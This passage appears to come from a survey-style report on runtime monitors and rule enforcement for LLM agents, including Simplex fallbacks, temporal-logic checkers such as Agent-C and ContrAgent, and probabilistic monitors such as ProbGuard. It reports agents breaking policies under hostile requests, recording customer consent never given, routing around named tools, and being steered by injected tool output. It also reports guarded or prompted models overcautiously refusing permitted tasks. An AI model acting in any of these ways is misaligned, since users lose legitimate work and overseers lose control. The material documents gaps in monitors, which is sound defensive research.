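If the agent ends up outside the winning region, the shield has no safe action available, and the designers need a fallback. Könighofer and colleagues suggest a fixed action, such as making a drone land. The Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, uses a complete second controller. A complex controller normally runs the system, and a simple, trusted one takes over when the complex one's command might be unsafe.

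*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that they can't prove correct and a slow one that they can. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. A checker then reads the result once to confirm that it is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the output is always correct.

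The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller is based on the Boeing 747's control laws, which had been in use for over 25 years and were well understood by engineers. According to Sha, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions the secondary one can handle, so that the secondary one can always take over.

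Simplex is easier to design than a full shield, which has to account for everything the agent could do next to stay safe. The designers only need to establish which states the fallback can handle, and the check rejects any command that might lead outside them.

### What could an office agent fall back on?

The obvious fallback is to do nothing. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, but the accounts assistant can usually stop paying invoices for a few hours without much harm. Doing nothing always satisfies rule A, and it satisfies rule C as long as the total is in the safe range, but it breaks rule B if a receipt is due. A longer stop would also bring late fees and angry suppliers.

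Handing control to the manager instead wouldn't meet Sha's standard for a trusted component, because he counts human operators among the components that nobody can verify. One of his examples is a hospital pump that must stay safe however often the patient presses the button for more painkiller. The manager may also be asleep when the assistant fails. An older language model would be a poor choice too. The 747's control laws were suitable because they were simple and well understood as well as old, and no language model is simple in that sense.

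The best candidate is probably a short conventional program that does only the routine part of the job. It could pay approved invoices to known suppliers, send a standard receipt for every payment the bank reports, and queue everything else for the manager. It couldn't resolve a disputed bill, but a programmer could test it thoroughly or even prove it correct.

Sha sets three conditions for the trusted part of such a system, and all of them apply here. First, the assistant must not be able to corrupt the program or the data the program relies on. If the assistant can edit the supplier database, even a correct program could pay a fraudster. Second, the program must run in time, so it needs its own timer for receipts and can't depend on the assistant to start it. Third, it must keep working when the assistant crashes or gets stuck in a loop.

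The harness also needs to detect when to switch to the fallback. For payments, it can compare the day's total with the limit or look for a matching approval. Much of an office agent's other work has no such test. If the agent sends the printing company a rude or misleading reply about a late invoice, the reply won't exceed any payment limit, so the fallback won't take over.

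## How are temporal rules applied to an LLM agent's tool calls?

Several research groups have built enforcers for LLM agents since 2025, and most share a basic design. The harness already carries out every tool call, so it can also hold each call until a monitor has checked it. The systems differ in the rules they can express and in what happens to the agent after a refusal.

### From a proposed call to a verdict

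Suppose the accounts assistant proposes at 11:00 to pay Birch 400 euros, and the manager hasn't approved the invoice. The check takes five steps.

1. Intercept: the harness receives the tool call and holds it. A place where an action waits for a verdict is a decision point.
2. Ground: the monitor works out which of the rule's basic statements are true. Here it reads the supplier and the amount from the call and concludes that pay(Birch, 400) would be true. This step is called grounding.
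3. Advance: the monitor updates its state as if the payment had happened. Its table has no approval for Birch, so the verdict on rule A would become "false".
4. Respond: the harness allows the call, blocks it, redirects the agent to another action or escalates the decision to a person.
5. Explain: in place of the bank's answer, the model receives a message that Birch's invoice lacks an approval and that it can request one.

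The update in the third step has to be provisional. ContrAgent, built by Xiao and colleagues, removes a rejected call from the trace, so a blocked payment doesn't leave rule A permanently violated. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) go further by trying each call on a copy of the simulated world before committing it. In their simulated missions, which included evacuating casualties, a planner that didn't know the rules usually violated them. With the check in place, it never violated them, and four out of five episodes in which a call was refused still reached an acceptable outcome.

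The reliability of grounding depends on the source of the facts. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a gate that accepts facts from real tool results and users' messages but never from the model's own claims. If the assistant writes that the manager has approved Birch's invoice, such a gate ignores that claim and checks for the manager's reply.

The monitor also needs a memory. *ActPlane* (2026) tests enforcement on 38 rules from 15 code repositories, 18 of which involve more than one event, such as running the tests before committing a change. A checker that examines each call separately can't tell whether the tests have run. (The researchers deliberately chose rules of both kinds, so the 18 doesn't show how common such rules are.)

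### Rules outside the context window

The monitor keeps the rule and the relevant history in its own storage, where compaction can't affect them. Chen's constraint pinning preserves the wording of rule C but not the day's total, which the monitor also keeps.

*Ghost in the Context* (2026) measures the actions agents propose separately from those they carry out. A summary can weaken a policy while keeping text that looks like it, for instance by retaining "payments need approval" but dropping the 24 hours. Guards outside the context blocked every violation that their rule language could express, although the models kept proposing forbidden actions. An agent whose context has lost a rule will therefore waste some attempts, but the refusal message puts the rule back into its context when the agent tries to break it.

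These methods can enforce a rule, such as the manager's "don't pay the printer until the posters arrive," only after a person or program has turned it into a check.

### Triggers and checks

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing such checks. Each rule has a trigger, a list of conditions and at least one enforcement action. Rule A might look like this:

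```
rule @approved_payment
trigger pay
check !approved_in_last_24h
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the assistant is about to pay and the approval is missing or too old, the harness asks the user whether to proceed. AgentSpec's three other responses are to stop the run, to perform an action the developer chose in advance, and to tell the model to reconsider its plan, which leaves the decision with the model. AgentSpec can intervene before an action, after its result arrives, and when the agent declares that it has finished.

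Each condition is a Python function that returns true or false and can read the history of the task, so a programmer could write approved_in_last_24h by hand. But the language has no operators for "always" or "once in the past", so the programmer has to write all the logic about time inside the function. Rule B is more awkward to express because the passing of an hour isn't one of AgentSpec's general triggers, though developers can add their own.

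Wang and colleagues tested the language on three kinds of agent. Without the rules, a simulated household robot carried out up to 79% of the unsafe instructions in some categories. With the rules it carried out none, but its success on safe tasks fell from 59% to 54%. An autonomous vehicle obeyed the traffic laws in all eight driving scenarios tested. For an agent that writes and runs code, the researchers report that the rules caught over 90% of risky programs. Evaluating the conditions took less than three milliseconds on average.

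In the coding test, the rules flagged 333 programs, and the researchers allowed 58 of them after reading the code and finding it harmless. At that rate, a manager reviewing every flagged payment would find about one in six alarms unnecessary. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks that they tested, so the high scores show that the language can express such rules. They are weaker evidence of how well the rules would handle risks that nobody had described.

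### Asking a solver whether the rule can still hold

Agent-C does have temporal operators. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, give it a language in which "Before" requires an earlier tool call and "After" requires a later one. Without its time limit, rule A becomes:

Before( pay(supplier = s₁, amount = m₁), True, approve(supplier = s₂, amount = m₂), s₁ == s₂ && m₁ == m₂ )

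An approval with the same supplier and amount must come before any payment. "True" means that the rule covers all payments, not just those above, say, 100 euros. Rules can also use the output of earlier calls and look up current data through read-only functions. One of the retail rules uses such a lookup to check that an order belongs to the customer asking about it.

Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic, where t and t′ are positions in the trace:

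∀t ( toolₜ = pay → ∃t′ < t ( toolₜ′ = approve and both calls have the same supplier and amount ) )

The symbol ∃ means "there is". Agent-C then passes the rule, the trace so far and the proposed call to Z3, a solver that searches for values that make a set of logical conditions true. The call goes ahead if the trace could still continue in a way that satisfies the rule. Otherwise, the call fails the test because it would make the violation permanent, which corresponds to the "false" verdict of a three-valued monitor. The payment to Birch fails because no future event can put an approval before it.

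The solver allows a payment that requires a receipt, because the receipt could still follow. It checks only what is logically possible and has no model of the agent's surroundings, so it would allow the payment even if the mail server were down and no receipt could go out for a day. A shield with an adequate model would account for the outage.

When a tool call fails a check, Agent-C makes the model choose again. With open-weight models, it can intervene while the model is still writing the call. It discards only the argument if the type is wrong, and goes back to the tool's name if the finished call breaks a rule. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this requires, so with GPT-5 and Claude, Agent-C has to request a whole new call. In a test with the small Qwen3-8B model on retail tasks, intervening mid-call completed 42% of tasks, compared with 37% when requesting whole new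 calls, and the model wrote 40% fewer tokens. After a set number of failures, Agent-C gives the model an error message to read before its next attempt.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace complies with the rules, it still complies after any tool call that Agent-C allows. The proof assumes that no other process changes the data behind the tools, which is reasonable for a simulated shop. But the accounts assistant shares its data with a manager who can block a supplier at any time and a bank that can debit the account. Its company therefore couldn't rely on the proof for rules that look up such data.

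### The Agent-C experiments

The main test used τ-bench, a set of 115 retail and 50 airline customer-service simulations in which a language model plays the customer. Kamath and colleagues added 17 hostile tasks to each group, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as a refund to a different payment method. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policy throughout. Utility is the share of ordinary tasks that it also completed correctly.

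| Model and setting | Conformance without Agent-C, ordinary tasks | Conformance without Agent-C, hostile tasks | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93% | 24% | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% | 47% | 42% | 44% |
| GPT-5, retail | 92% | 71% | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71% | 78% | 38% | 43% |

With Agent-C, conformance was 100% in every case. Without it, conformance over all 199 tasks was 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5. Those two figures depend a good deal on the mix of tasks, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in only 12 of the 34 hostile ones.

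Refusing calls made the agents slightly more useful, partly because utility counts only tasks in which the agent obeyed the rules, and partly because an agent can correct a mistake that was blocked. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes the same effect with small Python checks on a call's arguments and the database. These checks stopped changes that would have made the task impossible to complete.

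Kamath and colleagues also ran AgentSpec with the same policies on three open-weight models. Average conformance was 38% with no guardrail, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. They attribute part of AgentSpec's shortfall to rules about stored data that it can't express. Although Kamath and colleagues developed Agent-C, their results didn't favor it on every measure. With the largest model, the agent completed 39% of airline tasks using AgentSpec and 36% using Agent-C.

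### What 100% conformance covers

A score of 100% means the agent's tool calls obeyed the rules as the researchers wrote them. The proof already guarantees this for the formal version of the rules, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software works as designed. An agent that refused every request could get the same score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C still failed more than half of the airline tasks.

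Some of the facts behind the verdicts are also less reliable than the logic. Agent-C's trace consists of tool calls, so a customer's consent must be recorded as one. The researchers therefore added a tool called action_confirmed, which only records the customer's approval. If the model calls this tool too early and nothing else checks the customer's answer, the trace will show an approval the customer never gave.

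The tasks were also short, each covering a single customer's request with a fixed set of tools. A company that uses an assistant for a year may later connect it to a new tool for card payments, and a rule that mentions only "pay" won't apply to that tool. An agent with command-line access can avoid the named tools altogether. The *ActPlane* tests include such cases, in which the agent causes the forbidden effect through another program it started.

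### Contracts with two sides

ContrAgent, from September 2026, expresses each rule as a contract with an assumption about what the agent's surroundings must supply and a guarantee about how the agent must behave if they do. For rule A, the assumption might be that the approval system returns valid records, and the guarantee that the assistant pays only what those records cover. If the approval system starts returning invalid records, the monitor reports a failed assumption, and the company knows to repair that system instead of the assistant.

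Both parts are formulas in a version of linear temporal logic for finite traces. ContrAgent treats each session as a trace that ends, and it gives its final verdict on unfinished duties at that point. The basic statements come from a fixed vocabulary: a certain tool is called, an argument matches a pattern, the caller holds a permission, or a count is below a limit. Each formula corresponds to a finite automaton, and the monitor keeps running counts and totals outside the automaton so that it stays finite. In practice, the software rewrites the formula after each event, so the work per check doesn't grow with the length of the trace. On one benchmark, checking a call against 38 to 65 contracts typically took 0.1 milliseconds.

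Each contract specifies whether a violation leads to a block, a safe alternative or a question to a person. The rejection message to the model can include the next step, such as "the action issue_refund was rejected: call check_policy first". A contract can also require a particular next action and reject everything else until the agent takes it. That would be too strict for rule B, because the assistant has to wait for the bank's notice before it can write the receipt.

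Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, which has customer-service tasks from seven fields, including banking, healthcare and hotels. The written procedure permits some tasks and forbids others. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 40 tasks per field.

| Method | Success on permitted tasks | Safety on forbidden tasks | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the procedure | 91% | 32% | None |
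| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The rise in safety from 32% to 98% is measured against a model that had never received the rules, so the prompted model is a more useful comparison. It was nearly as safe as ContrAgent but refused many requests that it should have granted, and this got worse as the procedures grew longer. It completed only 18% of permitted tasks with ten or more constraints, while the agent under ContrAgent completed all of them. The language model that judged each call blocked legitimate work even more often.

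The difference was larger with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Safety fell to 45% when the procedure was in the prompt and stayed at 98% under ContrAgent. Success under ContrAgent fell from 90% to 68%, since a monitor can block bad calls but can't make the model more capable.

Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent's code began as the company's open-source Sponsio software, so they have a commercial interest in the result. In one respect, the experiment is better designed than one that only measures conformance, because it uses SOPBench's own labels for forbidden tasks and SOPBench's own scoring of outcomes.

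In another experiment, the researchers replayed recorded attacks in which a tool's output contained hidden instructions. Across 22 models, contracts written without knowledge of the attacks would have cut the success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks that would still have succeeded, 82% involved no malicious tool call, so a check on tool calls can't stop them. Some distracted the agent from its task, and others planted a false statement in its reply to the user.

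### What happens after a refusal

The response to a violation can matter as much as detecting it. In the healthcare part of SOPBench, ContrAgent had a lower success rate than the unguarded model because the agent sometimes didn't try again after a refusal, even though it was allowed to.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) compared two ways for a harness to respond to rule violations: blocking the faulty call with a warning, or ending the run after repeated violations of the same rule. It tested seven models on artificial tasks that required up to 50 tool calls in a set order. Blocking with a warning improved compliance in five models and led to higher compliance than ending runs in six. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's compliance score, for example, rose from 0.60 to 0.87 with warnings but fell to 0.53 when the harness could end the run, because a terminated agent can't recover from its mistake.

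The gentler setting wouldn't be acceptable for payments because the harness let a blocked call through if the model repeated it unchanged, though the models seldom did. For rule A, the company would want the same explanatory message, but with a block that holds however often the assistant tries. The two models that did worse with warnings were already among the most compliant, and Elkoussy and Perez don't offer a general explanation of when enforcement helps.

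Stopping an agent partway through a job can do damage. If the agent pays an invoice and the harness ends the run before the payment is recorded, a later run may pay it again. One remedy is to check the whole job before the first step. According to *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a system called CaMeLoT does this by turning the agent's plan into a finite-state model and testing it against temporal rules. But an always-on agent can plan only a limited number of steps ahead, because its next step often depends on something that hasn't arrived yet, such as an email.

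*PolicyGuide* (2026) tries to prevent the refusals. Before the agent answers each user message, a second language model reads the policy and the history and advises on the next permitted step. Ordinary code tracks the position in the workflow and removes calls that aren't authorised at that point. The advice may be wrong, but the record of what has happened doesn't depend on either model's memory.

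### From a policy document to a formula

Someone has to translate a company's written policies into formulas, but few accounts departments employ anyone who can. Language models can help by drafting the formulas, although Ferrando argues that the drafts can't be trusted without checking, since a subtle flaw in a rule undermines the guarantee that the monitor is supposed to provide.

In the AgentSpec experiments, OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules from safety requirements and a few examples, but the rules missed some unsafe behavior. For a household robot, 96% of the actions the rules stopped were unsafe, but the rules caught only 71% of all unsafe actions. Its rules also prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios and caught 87% of risky programs.

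Some rules were too narrow. When o1 was told to protect important system files, it listed the files from its examples and missed similar ones. A speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane. Other rules were too broad, such as a ban on pouring any liquid, which stopped the robot from watering a plant. A drafted version of rule A could go wrong in the same ways. It might cover only the suppliers named in the examples, or require approval before every tool call that mentions money.

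Agent-C's results were better, but they come from one policy, tested with one small model on ordinary tasks only. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the retail policy, and an agent using the translated rules matched the scores obtained with the handwritten ones, with 100% conformance and 42% utility. The translation contained some redundant checks.

ContrAgent gives the language model less freedom. The model first drafts a formula with placeholders, roughly "no [action] until [approval]". A conventional program then fills the placeholders from the fixed vocabulary, so the model can't invent a statement the monitor can't check. The software translates the finished formula back into plain language for a person to review. The experiments used libraries that people had inspected, and Xiao and colleagues leave fully automatic translation to future work.

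A temporal rule can translate a policy faithfully and still be a bad rule to enforce. In a test of recorded customer-service conversations, the policies forbade agents to send the customer text and call a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke this rule in at least 97% of the conversations that otherwise ended correctly. Enforcing it would have interrupted almost all of the model's successful work over a procedural violation. Someone who knows the business has to decide which violations to block and which to only log.

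### Conflicting and missing rules

Before the agent starts, ContrAgent checks its library of contracts for contradictions by testing whether any trace could satisfy all the assumptions and guarantees together. If none could, it lists the smallest sets of conflicting contracts so that a person can fix them.

This test can miss conflicts that arise only after a particular event. Suppose one contract requires the next action after every payment to be a receipt, and another requires it to be a ledger update. The assistant can't do both next, but a trace without any payments satisfies both contracts, so the test finds no contradiction. It would detect the conflict if the company added a contract requiring at least one payment.

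*Tether* (2026) applies a stricter test to a policy by trying to prove that no sequence of permitted actions, however long, can reach a bad state the user describes. A language model tries to write the proof, and the proof checker Lean verifies the result. If the attempt fails, the system searches for a sequence that does reach the bad state. For the accounts assistant, the bad state could be a day on which it has paid out more than 5,000 euros. A proof that covers traces of any length suits an agent that never finishes, but the user still has to think of the bad state.

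Missing rules are harder to find because the monitor has nothing to report. The company's version of rule A lets the assistant pay Acme's 900 euros twice on one approval, and a conformance report for that day would show no violations.

Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded SOPBench runs in which an agent had done something forbidden, and their library of contracts caught 75%. Correcting the most influential basic statement in every trace raised this by only 0.3 percentage points, so the researchers attribute the remaining quarter to missing contracts. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the live test, the contracts caught only 55% of 95 unsafe runs. This is hard to reconcile with the live safety score of 98%, though the recorded runs may contain harder cases.

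The researchers could count the misses because the benchmark labels every run as safe or unsafe. A company has no such labels, so it learns about a missing rule when Acme returns the second payment, or when an accountant compares the bank statement with the invoices. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) mentions TRACE, a system that turns users' corrections to coding agents into enforced rules. TRACE could shorten the delay between noticing an error and preventing the next one, but it still relies on a user noticing the error, and an assistant gets few corrections while it works at night.

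### Deadlines and separate sessions

These systems handle the order of events better than the time between them. Agent-C's "Before" refers to positions in the trace, so the 24-hour limit in rule A would need a separate function that looks up the approval's age. ContrAgent can measure the time since an event only through an addition that its formal model leaves out. AgentLTL's benchmark has no rules about timing. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, which can trace an event's origins across several cooperating agents. According to Xiao and colleagues, FORGE can require an approval before a payment but not a receipt after one.

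The monitor's memory also tends to last no longer than a session. *NEXUS* (2026) shows why memory matters within a session. In a benchmark of 120 multi-turn sessions, a monitor that judged each turn separately missed all the critical cases, such as the agent sending out data it had read two turns earlier. With a record of the session, the monitor caught them all. An always-on agent may read the data in one session and send it in another, so a monitor that remembers only the current session could miss the connection.

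ContrAgent also keeps its counters per session. If the assistant makes Monday's three payments in three sessions, each counter starts at zero and reaches at most 1,800 euros, so no contract fails even though the payments total 5,200 euros. The company could avoid this by storing the day's total in a database that every session reads, or by having the rule fetch the total from the bank.

Some restrictions are harder to carry over. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes a monitor that tightens its limits whenever the agent reads sensitive data and never loosens them during the session. If the monitor reset these limits overnight, the agent could read a confidential contract on Monday and email it to a stranger on Tuesday. If it kept them permanently, the agent would eventually read something sensitive from every part of the business,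 and the monitor would then block it from sending anything. Benchmarks made of single sessions can't show which failure a company would meet first.

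## Can software predict what an LLM agent will do next?

A rule checker can block a payment that breaks a rule, but it can't block a missing receipt, because the agent breaks that rule by failing to act, which leaves no tool call to block. Preventing this requires a warning while someone can still act. Shields predict violations in systems like water tanks and traffic lights, using a model of everything that could happen next. No ready-made model like this exists for an LLM agent with email, a browser and a bank account, so several research groups have tried to learn one from records of past runs.

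### The part of the shield that survives

According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a shield needs a model of the surroundings and a safety rule that software can check against it, and an LLM agent typically has neither. A shield's designers would have to list every situation the accounts assistant could be in, and every way the manager, the bank or a supplier could respond, before they could work backwards from the unsafe states. An email can contain any text, so the list would never be complete.

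The shield's final step checks one proposed action and doesn't depend on that calculation. The harness can still hold a payment and test whether the history plus this payment obeys rule A. Ferrando proves that such a gate keeps an agent's completed actions within a safety rule under four conditions: every action must pass through the gate, the system must check and carry out actions one at a time, the gate must reject every violating action, and rejected actions must not happen. None of these conditions involves a forecast, but without a forecast the gate would allow the 800-euro payment that leaves too little money for the electricity debit.

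### How ProbGuard learns a model

*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025), called Pro2Guard in earlier versions, describes a monitor that uses earlier runs to estimate risk. The monitor estimates what the agent and its surroundings together are likely to do, whereas a shield accounts for anything the agent might attempt.

An expert first chooses a few yes-or-no questions that matter for safety. For a household robot that mustn't leave a stove unattended, the questions are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. The monitor tracks only the answers, which together make up the robot's state. Each recorded run becomes a sequence of states.

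The software then counts how often one state follows another. In the stove example, the records contain 184 moves from the state where the stove is off and the robot is in the kitchen. The stove was on at the next step in 31 of them, which gives a probability of 17%. The table of these probabilities is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

A small set of records will lack some moves that could happen. ProbGuard gives them a small probability by adding one to every count:

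P(s → t) = (n(s, t) + 1) / (n(s) + k(s))

Here n(s, t) is the number of recorded moves from state s to state t, n(s) is the total number of recorded moves from s, and k(s) is the number of different moves from s that the expert considers possible. If a state has one safe and one unsafe successor, and all 30 recorded moves from it went to the safe one, the estimated chance of the unsafe move is 1/32, or about 3%.

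While the agent works, the monitor looks up the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state from its current one. If this probability is below a threshold, θ, the monitor intervenes, so a higher θ makes the monitor stricter. It can stop the agent or add a warning to the prompt and let the agent reconsider. Because the software calculates the probabilities in advance, each check takes less than 50 milliseconds with up to 32 states.

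### A four-state chain for receipts

Suppose the company wants an early warning for rule B. It divides the hour after each payment into two half-hours and builds a chain with four states. The figures are invented.

| Current state | Next: receipt sent | Next: second half-hour | Next: deadline missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half-hour, receipt due | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Second half-hour, receipt due | 70% | 0% | 30% |
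| Receipt sent | Final state | | |
| Deadline missed | Final state | | |

Let r(s) be the risk of eventually missing the deadline from state s. It is 1 once the deadline has passed and 0 once the receipt is out. For the other states, it is the average of the risks that could come next, weighted by their probabilities:

r(s) = Σ P(s → t) × r(t)

The risk is 6% in the first half-hour (20% of 30%) and 30% in the second, so the chances of staying safe are 94% and 70%. The threshold determines which of these states triggers an alert to the manager. The next table shows the result for 1,000 payments, assuming that the manager always reacts in time.

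| Threshold θ | When the monitor alerts the manager | Alerts | Needless alerts | Receipts still missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Never | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 80% | After half an hour without a receipt | 200 | 140 | 0 |
| 95% | After every payment | 1,000 | 940 | 0 |

The middle setting is the best of the three, but a simple timer set to 30 minutes would send the same 200 alerts. The chain adds only the estimate that three in ten of those alerts will be needed.

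Choosing better states helps more than choosing a better threshold. Suppose the assistant has saved a note about the receipt for 140 of the 200 payments that reach the second half-hour, and misses the deadline for only 4 of those. It has no note for the other 60 and misses the deadline for 56 of them. If the company adds "note saved" to the state, the monitor can alert the manager about only those 60. The manager then gets four unnecessary alerts and no alert for four receipts that miss the deadline.

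ProbGuard's standard calculation covers an unlimited period, and over an endless series of payments, a missed receipt becomes almost certain. The same is true of the small risks that a probabilistic shield permits. The company therefore has to ask for the risk over one payment or one day at a time.

### What happened in the tests

Wang and Wei tested ProbGuard on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini, using 30 recorded runs per task to learn each chain.

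| Response and threshold | Unsafe tasks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 41% | 59% |
| Stop, θ = 30% | 29% | 49% |
| Stop, θ = 50% | 21% | 41% |
| Stop, θ = 70% | 5% | 20% |
| Stop, θ = 90% | 3% | 10% |
| Warn the agent, θ = 90% | 14% | 48% |

Without a monitor, every task ended as either unsafe or completed, so the drop in each column roughly shows which tasks the monitor stopped. At every threshold, about half of the stopped tasks would have finished safely. If the monitor had stopped tasks at random, that share would have been 59%, so the predictions were only modestly better than chance at picking out the dangerous tasks. Warnings worked much better than stops. They cut the unsafe share by 27 percentage points and the completed share by 12, because the agent could correct its plan and carry on.

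The second test used Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't contain a language model. The monitor gave a warning in all seven scenarios that led to a traffic violation or a collision. At a threshold of 30%, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. The false-alarm rate rose to 75% at a threshold of 50% and to 100% at 70%, the threshold that gave the study's longest advance warning, 38.66 seconds.

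*SafetyDrift* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents' tool use, with five levels of risk and 2,375 moves from 285 recorded runs. An agent at the second level had a 13% chance of a violation at the next step. Exposure to data can only increase in this model. That suits a single task, but an agent that runs for months could reach a high level early and stay there.

### The statistical guarantee

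With enough recorded runs, ProbGuard's estimate comes with a guarantee of the "probably approximately correct" kind. If p is the true probability of staying safe and p̂ the estimate, then:

Pr( |p̂ − p| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, an estimate from the records has at least a 95% chance of being within 10 percentage points of the truth. According to Wang and Wei, the property that ProbGuard checks needs 185 to 1,016 runs to reach that accuracy. A stronger version, which doesn't treat unrecorded moves as impossible, needs 530 to 100,000 runs for the household tasks. The experiments used 30 runs, so the guarantee covers none of the monitors they tested. The researchers acknowledge this, and wanted to see whether a monitor with little data would be useful.

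The guarantee also depends on the Markov assumption, that the current state contains everything in the past that affects what comes next. The receipts example breaks this assumption when the state omits the saved note. More data would make the estimate of the 30% average more precise, but that average would still be wrong for both groups of payments. The guarantee limits only the error from having too few records, not the error from badly chosen states. It also assumes that the recorded runs resemble the ones the monitor will judge.

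### Robots in a known space

The problem is easier when designers know the agent's surroundings. Xiao and colleagues describe Safety Chip, a 2024 system for robots that turns rules written in linear temporal logic into a filter that removes unsafe actions from the robot's options. Later tools automate more of the modelling. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that generates a complete model of a simulated grid world with one command, including a 10% chance of slipping on certain tiles, then calculates the risk of every action in every state. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) use such a model to simulate a few steps ahead and choose the safe action with the best prospects.

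Engineers can verify a language model's decisions if they have a model of its surroundings. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) shows how, but the method requires that the language model always give the same answer to the same prompt and remember nothing between decisions. Always-on agents don't meet the second condition because, by definition, they keep memory between decisions.

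### Modelling the tools instead of the agent

Office software is more predictable than the agent that operates it. For example, a file system responds to a delete command the same way whichever model sends it. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) uses this predictability to rebuild much of the shield.

Engineers choose the yes-or-no statements, list the types of tool call, and list the possible outcomes of each call. The software estimates the probabilities of the outcomes from logs and works out a range around each one that the data can't rule out. It then calculates the worst risk from each state s over k steps, written V:

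V(s, k) = the largest value of Σ q(t) × V(t, k − 1), over every permitted call and every set of probabilities q within the ranges

V is 1 in an unsafe state. The software removes permitted calls until the risk over the whole task is within a chosen limit. If the logs contain no example of a call in some state, the software treats every listed outcome as possible and blocks the call if any of them could lead to harm.

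That caution mattered in a test on a simulated file system. The logs came from 4,000 tasks by a well-behaved scripted agent and contained no dangerous actions. A shield that treated the logged frequencies as the true probabilities certified zero risk, but an adversarial agent still caused harm every time. The cautious version blocked that agent completely while forbidding only 4% of the possible combinations of state and call. The same shield, unchanged, then supervised seven agents, six of them language models, for 150 tasks each, and none caused harm. Without the shield, the worst agent caused harm in 85% of its tasks.

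The guarantee still holds after a change of model, as long as the tools, permissions and definition of harm stay the same. It doesn't extend easily to an agent that never finishes, because the allowance for error grows with the number of steps if the chosen statements leave out relevant history. The file-system tasks allowed ten tool calls each. An allowance of 2% per step, in the paper's measure, adds 10 percentage points to the risk over ten steps. Over a hundred steps it adds 100 points, which makes the guarantee meaningless. The method also excludes environments that respond differently to different agents. This may rule out the accounts assistant, since a supplier's reply may depend on how the model worded its email.

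### Asking a language model for the forecast

A language model can also predict the consequences of each action. *SafePred* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer, and *SafeMCP* (2026) trains a model to predict the state after a tool call. This approach doesn't require writing a list of states, but the forecasts come without any guarantee.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested whether such forecasts help. On digital office tasks, checking actions against a forecast raised the safety scores of all four models by 3 to 10 points out of 100, but used about six times as many tokens. On household tasks, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose for only one of the four. Several models that predicted the risk of the next action fairly well missed many more of the risks that came later, although their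 overall accuracy looked stable because most actions are harmless.

The researchers then corrupted the forecasts for one model, Qwen3.5-27B. Replacing the explanations with irrelevant text raised its safety score by 3 points compared with the real forecasts and lowered its task completion score by 10. Reversing the forecasts gave the highest safety score, 90, but task completion fell to 14. Some of the improvement in safety therefore came from interrupting the agent, whether or not the prediction was right.

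### Why predictions go out of date

Every learned predictor relies on the agent's future behavior resembling its past records, and this becomes less likely the longer the agent runs. Its memory grows, so it may act differently in the same state in June because of a note it saved in March. Developers add tools that aren't in the records, and companies replace the model every few months. If the accounts assistant makes four payments per working day, collecting records of 185 payments takes about nine weeks. Collecting 1,016 takes a year, and by then many of the records may come from a model the company no longer uses.

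*Agent Drift* (2026) projects that behaviour could degrade in nearly half of long-running agents, but that figure comes from a simulation. Better evidence comes from studies of how warning thresholds transfer. Many monitors set their thresholds by conformal prediction, which needs no assumption about how the risk scores are distributed. The developer runs the monitor on n safe runs, records the highest score in each and sorts these scores from low to high. To limit false alarms to a share α of safe runs, the developer sets the threshold to the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 runs and a limit of 5%, the threshold is the 95th score. The limit holds for new runs only if they are exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that nothing systematic distinguishes the two groups.

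*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sets thresholds this way for a small neural network that scores each action in about 25 milliseconds. The network raised false alarms in 4% of safe runs when tested on new runs from the benchmark used for calibration, and in 10% to 29% on three other benchmarks with the same thresholds. Lin and colleagues suggest recalibrating with data from the setting where the monitor will run.

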